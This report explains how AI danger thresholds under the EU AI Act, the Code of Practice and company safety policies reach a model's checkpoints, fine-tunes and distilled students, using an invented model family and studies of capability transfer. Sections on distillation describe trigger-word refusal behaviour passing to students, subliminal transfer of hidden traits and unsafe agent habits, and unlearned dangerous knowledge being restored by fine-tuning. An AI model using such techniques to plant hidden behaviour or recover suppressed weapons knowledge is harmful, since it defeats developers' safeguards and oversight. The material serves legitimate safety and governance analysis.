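# When an AI model crosses a danger threshold: the legal status of its checkpoints, fine-tunes and distilled descendants

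## Model families and the triggers that catch one of their members

In AI regulation, a danger threshold is a condition that places extra duties on the developer of any AI model that meets it. These duties may include testing the model for particular hazards, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents. Some thresholds are amounts of training computation, and others are abilities, such as the ability to help someone with modest technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots) since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to fine those makers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note. AI companies have also set their own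 thresholds in published safety policies.

Most of these rules refer to "a model", but developers seldom make just one. They keep saved copies from earlier stages of training, and they make variants with stronger or weaker safeguards and compressed copies that are cheaper to run. Customers and partners adapt the models they receive, and developers train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. When one member of such a family is found to have crossed a threshold, its *relatives*, meaning all the models linked to it by shared weights or by training on its outputs, may be nearly as capable or far less so. If the rule mentions only the model that crossed, the legal status of its relatives is unclear.

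### How one training effort yields many models

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers. It starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs a vast quantity of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pre-training gives a model most of its general knowledge and has traditionally taken most of the computing. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of a model's skill at long reasoning and at using software tools comes from this stage.

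Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. Each is a complete model that anyone with the file can run or train further. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports test results for those models. It mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

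Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two *versions* of one model, with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic released the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June 2026. Some safeguards are classifiers outside the weights that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Others, such as refusing to discuss weapon-making, are trained into the weights and can be removed only by changing them. Versions can also differ in the tools they can use, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

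Some copies are made by arithmetic on existing weights, without further training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and the result can have a mixture of their skills.

A *fine-tune* is a model made by further training an existing model's weights, typically on a small, specialised dataset and with a tiny fraction of the original computing. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, and someone else might train it to stop refusing requests. The starting model is the *parent* and the new one its *descendant*.

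*Distillation* transfers abilities from one model to another without copying any weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce answers generated by another, the teacher. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different internal design. Its developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only ordinary access to its answers.

The boundary between one model and the next is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that blur it. They treat everything a *provider* does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and treat modifications by other companies separately. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places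 it on the market under its own name. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### An invented family

Suppose a developer trains a model called P, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training) for pre-training and another 1 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The developer saves checkpoint C1 after pre-training and checkpoint C2 halfway through reinforcement learning. In month 8 a partner company receives C2's weights, and it later fine-tunes them with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to make F. A student model, S, has 50 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, some of them written by P. In month 10 the developer recognises that P has crossed a capability threshold.

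| Member | What it is | Training compute (FLOP) | Link to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Checkpoint after pre-training | 3 × 10^26 | Earlier state of P's weights |
| C2 | Checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning | 3.5 × 10^26 | Earlier state of P's weights; partner holds a copy from month 8 |
| P | The finished model | 4 × 10^26 | Crossing recognised in month 10 |
| F | The partner's fine-tune of C2 | 5 × 10^24, on top of C2's 3.5 × 10^26 | Common ancestor, C2 |
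| S | Student with 50 billion parameters | 3 × 10^24, plus P's work in writing its share of the tokens | Training on P's outputs, no shared weights |

### Counting compute

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties in this field for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model is in this class once its cumulative *training compute* exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities and to exclude purely diagnostic work such as safety testing. Providers may estimate this compute by multiplying the number of processors by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For many language models, they may instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter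 in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For S, this gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That sum must also include the compute P used to generate text for S, including discarded drafts, if the text is not publicly accessible. The compute used to train P does not count. Whether S stays under 10^25 therefore depends on how much text P generated for it and how large P is.

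*Thomson* (2026), the developers' paper on the Thomson and Snowdon models, breaks down their training stage by stage. For each stage of reinforcement learning, it adds 32 processors used only to run another language model that judged the outputs. For the larger Thomson model, it relies on rates of processor use measured on the smaller one. The Commission accepts such estimates if the provider believes they are accurate to within 30 per cent.

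P used 40 times the EU limit, which it passed when pre-training was one-thirtieth done. Its developer could have known before training began that P would cross the limit. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute at that stage and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross. So the *threshold crossing*, when the model meets the condition, need not come long before *recognition*, when the developer or a regulator learns of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of an international power to halt frontier training, makes compute the primary trigger largely because regulators can count it and act on it early. On this view, capability tests can miss risks that nobody has thought to test for, and are better used to adjust the compute limit over time.

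A high compute count is still only indirect evidence of danger, and it may be inaccurate. In all three jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares, including the EU and the United States, regulators rely on developers' own figures with no independent technical check. The EU's threshold has also not changed, while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Developers can also reach frontier capability while staying below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four routes that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute when the model runs. Most of these routes start from an existing model, so the compute trigger can also miss relatives of powerful models. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping compute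 as a first screen, alongside capability tests and monitoring after release.

### Testing for capability

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

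The EU's compute limit is also tied to a capability test. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The required capability level is meant to rise as the field advances. A provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still has risks that need managing. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the compute limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

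For a family of models, capability is harder to apply as a trigger than compute. A developer can add up the compute behind every member from its own records, but a capability test covers one version at one time, with particular prompts and tools and a particular amount of effort to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic's published results come from the final snapshots unless the company states otherwise. In the invented family, the tests that led to recognition in month 10 were run on P, while the partner holds C2, which had only half of P's reinforcement learning. P's score is consistent with two explanations. The dangerous skill may have come from pre-training, in which case even C1 has it in a raw form that a little fine-tuning might bring out. Or it may have appeared in the last stretch of reinforcement learning, in which case C2 and F may lack it.

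Which version is tested also matters. When Anthropic tested how well its new model could run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones and used simulated targets instead of people. Even a conclusive result would not have been about either of the two versions Anthropic released.

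The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, covers part of this. Signatories run lighter tests during a model's life, at points they can set by time, training compute or stage of development, and carry out a full risk assessment before release. Their testers get the version with the fewest safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" also means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. However, these are commitments by P's developer, and the partner's copy of C2 may since have gone through training that the developer never saw.

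### What a rule has to settle

A rule that attaches duties to P must specify which related models it also covers, who must fulfill the duties for each one, and when those duties begin.

Small differences in a rule's wording can change which models it covers. A rule for "models derived from P" would not cover C1 or C2, which are older than P, or F, which the partner built from C2. It would cover S, which contains none of P's weights, only if training on P's outputs counts as derivation. A rule for "models that share weights with P" would cover C1, C2 and F but not S. Neither rule depends on whether the model is dangerous.

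The duty may fall on more than one company. The developer holds P and both checkpoints, while the partner holds F and its own copy of C2. S might come from the developer's laboratory or from a customer who collected P's answers. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model, called a *downstream modifier*, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough guide for a significant change is one that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original developer may know more about the danger, but it cannot patch or delete a file on the partner's machines unless the partner cooperates.

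The date on which duties begin matters because P's family was already dispersed when the developer made its discovery. On the European Commission's reading, the duties for a model over the compute limit begin when it meets that condition, even if its provider failed to notify. For a model that the Commission designates because of equivalent capabilities, they begin when the provider learns of the decision. C2's cumulative training compute was 35 times the EU limit when the partner received it in month 8, so duties that begin when a model crosses the limit already applied. If P's only trigger had been a capability threshold, with duties beginning when the developer recognized the crossing in month 10, the partner would have received the weights two months before any duty existed.

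## How much dangerous capability each relative carries

In the invented family, the danger from the fine-tune F, the student S and the partner's early copy of C2 depends on how much of P's ability each one has. Researchers have measured inheritance directly for checkpoints and students, mostly in hacking, mathematics, programming and exam knowledge, where computers can score the answers. A relative of a very capable model is usually capable too, but how capable varies widely, and some abilities do not pass on at all.

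### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had examined the model before that release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. With a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

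AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that it already had access to. The model also failed a simulation called "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control network.

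Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. AISI said that later iterations of the same model can change estimates of frontier capability without a new release.

With only ten attempts each, a gap as wide as 3 against 6 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, even if both checkpoints had the same true success rate on The Last Ones. A wider set of tests gives better evidence of a real difference. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It puts the later checkpoint roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a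 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An early internal checkpoint scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On these measures, the early Mythos checkpoint was closer in capability to a competitor's model than to the later Mythos checkpoint.

Epoch AI also identifies AISI's newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, the institute's first published results understated the capabilities of the model the partners already had. An untested checkpoint can therefore be more capable than a tested one, even when both have the same name and were developed only a short time apart.

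### How further training lifts an earlier checkpoint

Neither AISI nor Epoch AI reports what Anthropic did to Mythos Preview between the two checkpoints. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more about its R1 family, including scores from several stages of training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. The training rewarded correct final answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and use of the required answer format, but not any particular way of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

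Guo and colleagues concluded that pre-trained checkpoints already have much of the potential for complex reasoning. To bring it out, a developer needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute. An outsider who holds an early checkpoint could supply all three without seeing the finished model. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempted answers in each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

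DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that performance jumped at step 8,200 of training, when the team doubled the maximum answer length from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens. A checkpoint saved just before that step would have scored well below the finished model, despite having completed nearly four-fifths of the training. Under a capability threshold set between those two scores, the checkpoint would have counted as safe, and its holder could have pushed it over the threshold by continuing the same procedure with longer answers.

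For this reason, C2's test score is only a lower limit on what the partner could get from it. C2 lacked the last 5 × 10^25 FLOP of P's reinforcement learning, and the partner used a tenth of that amount to train F. If the developer had spread its training over many subjects and the partner concentrated on one, F could have caught up with P in that subject with much less compute than C2 had missed.

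Further training can also lower some scores. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built the public R1 model from the same base in several stages, and the intermediate checkpoints, Dev1 to Dev3, did not improve on every test.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
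| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Arena-Hard, quality of answers to users (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1 was by far the best of the five at programming and at answering ordinary requests. R1-Zero, whose answers were less readable and mixed languages, still beat R1 on graduate-level science (GPQA) and on the olympiad. Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's weak reasoning to the small set of examples they trained it on. A regulator who tested only the finished R1 would have missed R1-Zero, the family's best performer in science. GPQA covers biology and chemistry as well as physics, although answering exam questions is very different from helping someone make a weapon.

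A fine-tune starts with its parent's weights, so it can reasonably be expected to keep most of its parent's abilities unless tests show otherwise. Modification often removes the safeguards trained into a model.

### What a student learns from its teacher

A student's abilities come from its own earlier training and from what it learns from the teacher's answers. In 2023 researchers thought this second source was small. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined the then popular practice of fine-tuning a weaker open model on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the models had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. The models reproduced ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. The paper concluded that imitators would need either an unwieldy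 amount of data or a better base model to catch up.

DeepSeek's results of January 2025 were much more favourable to distillation. The company trained smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families on worked reasoning from R1, and it reported that these students surpassed the original instruction-tuned versions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student also beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding. It adds that distillation worked better than running the same reinforcement learning on the small model directly, so a developer with access to a strong teacher's answers could produce a better small model than one who repeated the teacher's training method.

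The two findings are compatible. The 2023 imitators did improve on tasks that their data covered well, and DeepSeek's students learned from long worked solutions to the kind of problem they were later good at. A student seems to inherit what its teacher demonstrates at length, if its base model is good enough.

Earlier experiments had also suggested a capacity gap, in which a small student struggles to learn from a much stronger teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested for this gap in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, on tasks the student could not handle from its pre-training alone. The gap did not always appear, and the benefits of a stronger teacher could outweigh it, largely because such a teacher made more training data available. A student's small size is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

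Advantages can also pass through more than one generation. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares students with fewer than a billion parameters, trained on a few hundred articles to produce structured summaries. One teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and another was an ordinary chat model of the same size. Students of the R1-derived teacher scored 75.1 for summary quality, while students of the chat model scored 56.9, no better than the untrained base. On the 22 short articles in the test, however, the chat model's students were more faithful to the source, scoring 74 against 55. The largest teacher, a 120-billion-parameter model run by a commercial service, produced the least faithful student, which scored 36. A teacher's overall strength therefore does not predict every skill of its students.

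Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, ran a more controlled test, since they knew exactly what they had added to each teacher. They fine-tuned two small teachers on science questions from GPQA, then had them answer everyday instructions from Dolly, a public collection. The students trained only on those answers, which were unrelated to the science questions. The researchers then tested the students on GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

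| Student | Before distillation (%) | After distillation (%) | Its teacher (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2 | 27.3 | 56.6 | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 31.3 | 56.6 | 17% |
| Gemma-4B | 29.3 | 35.9 | 64.6 | 19% |
| Gemma-2B | 25.3 | 29.8 | 64.6 | 12% |

Every student gained, but none closed even a fifth of the gap. Diamond is a subset of GPQA's main question set, so the teachers' high scores partly reflect memorised answers, and the experiment is better evidence that particular knowledge leaks than that skill transfers. The gains are also small in absolute terms, since five points on the 198-question test is about ten more correct answers. As a check, the researchers distilled the Qwen3-0.6B student from a teacher without the GPQA training, and the student's score did not change.

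The same paper tests a behaviour that appears only when a request contains certain trigger words. The researchers trained teachers to refuse these requests and to behave normally otherwise. With the most effective trigger, the teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3 per cent. When the students instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, again on Dolly prompts, they refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent, although they had never seen an example with the trigger.

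A developer can read the full probabilities from its own model, whereas a customer usually receives only text. A student trained by the developer may therefore inherit behaviour that an outsider's student would not, including behaviour that ordinary testing of the teacher did not reveal. The experiment concerned refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden abilities.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

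Removing dangerous material from a teacher's answers before the student sees them may not fully control what the student inherits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this obstacle, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* the following year. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The researcher instructs a teacher to love cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter deletes any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, and the student trains on the rest without ever seeing the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

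Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, so the student changes in ways unrelated to the numbers. When they tried teachers and students with independent starting points, the preference did not transfer.

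Later work has made the shared starting point look less like a strict requirement. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models that may differ in initial weights, training data order or both. They compared each student's preference with those of control students, whose teachers had no special preference. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. With the same initial weights but a different data order, the figures were 47 per cent and 6.0 points. When both differed, they were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. The effect also passed weakly between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different architecture.

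This pattern also changed when Tang and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities on the students' own text. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The models were small and the traits were harmless, such as a liking for bears or a colour.

Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would occur in ordinary practice. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, it occurred with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A Qwen student trained and tested with one system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9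 per cent of its answers, against 8.9 per cent before training. Under a different system prompt, the same student mentioned them in 0.9 per cent.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that subliminal learning usually doesn't occur when all the student's weights can change. It became strong when they limited how far the student could move from its starting point, using either LoRA or an explicit penalty, and it grew with more data. However, Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights. The effect is real but unstable, so a developer who filters a teacher's answers can't be sure whether it will occur.

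Most of this work concerns preferences, such as a liking for wolves, rather than abilities. Mansurov and colleagues' experiments come closer to what the thresholds in laws and company policies cover. Students trained only on number sequences from the GPQA teachers gained about three points on average. Only one student had a control, and an unmodified teacher produced more than half of that student's gain, leaving a difference of three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the same student gained 6.3 points from a teacher trained on that test's practice questions and lost 2.6 with an unmodified one. Some knowledge can evidently pass through numbers alone, but these results give no evidence that a student could acquire a complex skill that way.

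Unsafe habits may pass to distilled models more easily than skills do. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, in the Llama and Qwen families. Students distilled from an unsafe teacher were more likely to choose a destructive action when their instructions were ambiguous, though they still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions. Their general performance did not suffer, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. The paper recommends testing both teacher and student on ambiguous cases, because inspecting the training data may reveal nothing.

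These experiments suggest that this kind of transfer to S, which has a different internal design from P, is weak as long as its makers trained it on P's text. If the developer had instead started a student from checkpoint C1, the student would have shared a starting point with its teacher, and filtering the text would have been less reassuring.

### Abilities the teacher has learned to suppress

Distillation can also fail to pass on an ability. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. This usually only hides the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning on the same subject brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student distilled from such a model would inherit the hidden knowledge.

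The researchers built a small language model of 100 million parameters and trained it on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for the dangerous ability. They then applied three standard unlearning methods until the model performed badly in Korean but still well in English. They trained a new model, with the same design but random initial weights, to match the unlearned model's outputs. They then tried to restore the Korean by fine-tuning each model on Korean text at several learning rates, and recorded the most successful attempt. The unlearned model recovered quickly. The new model recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The researchers found the same pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

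Another of their experiments shows why. They trained two models to copy a teacher that had never learned the forbidden subject. One started from random weights, and the other already knew the subject. Both came to match the teacher's answers almost perfectly. During fine-tuning, the model that had known the subject quickly regained it, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers in tests and still differ greatly in what they can do after a little more training.

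A model whose dangerous ability has been suppressed can thus have a fine-tune that is more dangerous than its distilled student. The fine-tune starts with the hidden knowledge in its weights and may recover the ability quickly. A student trained from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the suppressed ability.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version. They mixed the unlearned model's weights θ with random noise N and used distillation to repair the damage:

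θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

α sets how much of the old model is removed, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the weights don't change, and with both at 1 the model starts again from random weights. As α rose, the suppressed ability became harder to recover and the repair needed more compute. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining took.

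These results come from small models, and the gains shrank in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version (α = 0.25) to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with questions about biological and cyber weapons as the forbidden subject. The method made the knowledge harder to recover, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88 per cent, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. They think they may have trained the model for too short a time afterwards.

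The result also depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. *DUET* (2026) reports distilling a student from a teacher that had undergone very aggressive unlearning. The student lost much of its general knowledge and still did not forget the target material well.

Many commercial students, unlike the ones that Lee and colleagues trained, start from pre-trained models. DeepSeek's R1 students began as Qwen and Llama models, which had already learned chemistry and biology before they were trained on R1's answers. A teacher that suppresses a subject cannot remove knowledge of it from such a student.

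### Ancestry as a reason to test

A regulator or developer can use the family record to decide which models to test, but cannot read the results from it. Tests of C1 and C2 should include some further training on the dangerous subject, because DeepSeek's experience suggests that a checkpoint can score far lower before such training than after it. F needs testing in its current form. For S, the most useful facts are which subjects P's answers covered, whether S's makers had access to P's probabilities, and what S had already learned before distillation. Proof that S descends from P does not establish any of these facts, whatever duties the law attaches to students.

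A search confined to relatives would also miss models that gain a teacher's skill without training on its outputs. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a way to turn records of a strong model's work into written instructions for a weaker model to read while it does a task. On one spreadsheet benchmark, the instructions closed 84 per cent of the gap between the two models without changing the weaker model's weights.

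## Earlier checkpoints and other versions kept by the developer

When the developer in the invented family learns in month 10 that P has crossed a capability threshold, it still has C1 and C2 on its servers. It may also have a helpful-only version of P, quantised copies and a student trained in-house. The European Commission reads the AI Act as treating nearly all of these as the same model as P. The frontier AI laws of California and New York instead count each model's own training compute and require reports mainly on what the developer releases. None of these rules clearly requires the developer to go back and test C1.

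### One model from pre-training onwards

The AI Act expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce its risks, and to protect it against theft, throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider therefore needs to know which versions count as the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, small experimental runs before the main pre-training run do not start the lifecycle. Later work by the provider, or by someone else on its behalf, is part of the same model, even after release. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes such work as "never a new model", and the test based on a third of the original compute applies only to other companies.

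The Commission's stated reason for the broad reading is that distillation, quantisation and merging blur the line between one model and the next. The broad reading also closes a loophole: if each round of post-training counted as producing a new model, a provider could rename every update and start again with no record.

C1 and C2 are therefore stages of P. So is C0, a checkpoint that the developer saved early in pre-training, after 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the EU limit, but C0 is still part of a systemic-risk model because it is a stage of P.

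The lifecycle rule brings C0, C1 and C2 within the law without creating separate duties for each. The provider sends one notification, maintains one set of technical documents and runs one continuous risk assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider could do all this for P without ever testing C1. Including C1 mainly helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The office can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and the rule makes it harder for the provider to object that C1 is a different model.

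The AI Office began using these powers soon after it gained them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received it.

### A count that keeps running

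The provider's later work belongs to the same model, so the compute it uses is added to the same total. The European Commission expects a provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP to keep tracking the total after release. For example, if a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and a year later uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for further training to make an improved version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

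The original release may still be available, unchanged. If it and the improved version are one model, the original also appears to have become part of a systemic-risk model on the day the total passed the limit. The consequences would be greatest for a provider that had released the weights under a free licence, because open-source models lose their exemption from some documentation duties when they become systemic-risk models.

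Compute is harder to count when versions are developed in parallel. Suppose the provider instead makes two separate fine-tunes from the same base, one for programming and one for medicine, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each version then has 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP behind it, while the family as a whole has used 1.1 × 10^25. Treating the family as a single model suggests adding all the compute together. But the guidelines count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the programming fine-tune contributed nothing to the medical one, which suggests counting them separately. The smaller figure seems more sensible, because the limit is a stand-in for capability and no version has benefited from all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

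Later changes can also undo a successful rebuttal. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. A new round of reinforcement learning that raised the model's benchmark scores could well be such a change.

### A student trained in-house

The guidelines are less clear about the distilled model S if the developer of P made it. They list distillation as one way a provider may develop "a model". But the rule that a teacher's training compute does not count applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which implies that a teacher and its student can be the same model.

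On the other hand, the lifecycle starts with a large pre-training run, and S had its own if the developer trained it from random weights on 10 trillion tokens. S would then be a separate model, classified on its own compute and capabilities. If it fell outside the systemic-risk class, its provider would have only the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, chiefly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

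The answer is simpler if the developer built the student from C1's weights. The student would then come from P's pre-training run, and the guidelines would also require the developer to count the 3 × 10^26 FLOP already used to train those weights. The student would therefore be a systemic-risk model on either reading.

### Which versions a risk assessment takes in

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with versions more directly than the guidelines do, because signatories have to decide what to test. In a risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including at least the most advanced versions, their unprotected counterparts and the widely used ones, but when a signatory compares one model with another, the word means a single version.

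The assessment by P's developer must therefore cover P and its helpful-only version. It must also cover a small quantised copy if millions of people use it, even though that copy is less capable than P. It is less clear whether the assessment must cover C1. C1 probably has no safeguards, since the developer saved it before any safety training, but the Code's minimum list includes unprotected versions only of the most advanced models, and nobody uses C1.

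The list is only a minimum, so C1 still belongs in the assessment if it adds to the total risk. A thief who took C1 would have P's general knowledge without P's trained refusals, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much reinforcement learning can add to such a model. But a thief who could reach C1 could often also reach P, and would prefer it. An old checkpoint adds most to the risk when it is easier to steal than the finished model, for example because the developer left it on a research server or more staff can open it.

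The Code's security measures therefore apply to stored files as well as to models in use. A signatory must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. For unreleased weights, it keeps a registry of every device and location that holds them, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. At least every six months, it also checks which people and programs have access. These measures protect C1 much more firmly than the risk assessment does. But the registry lists where weights are stored, so the developer could not use it in month 10 to identify which stored files might share P's dangerous ability.

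An exemption weakens this protection. A signatory need not apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Under the Code's definition, this comparison applies to each version separately. C1 has had no reinforcement learning and might score below a good open model that has. If so, the developer could treat C1 as exempt while still protecting P.

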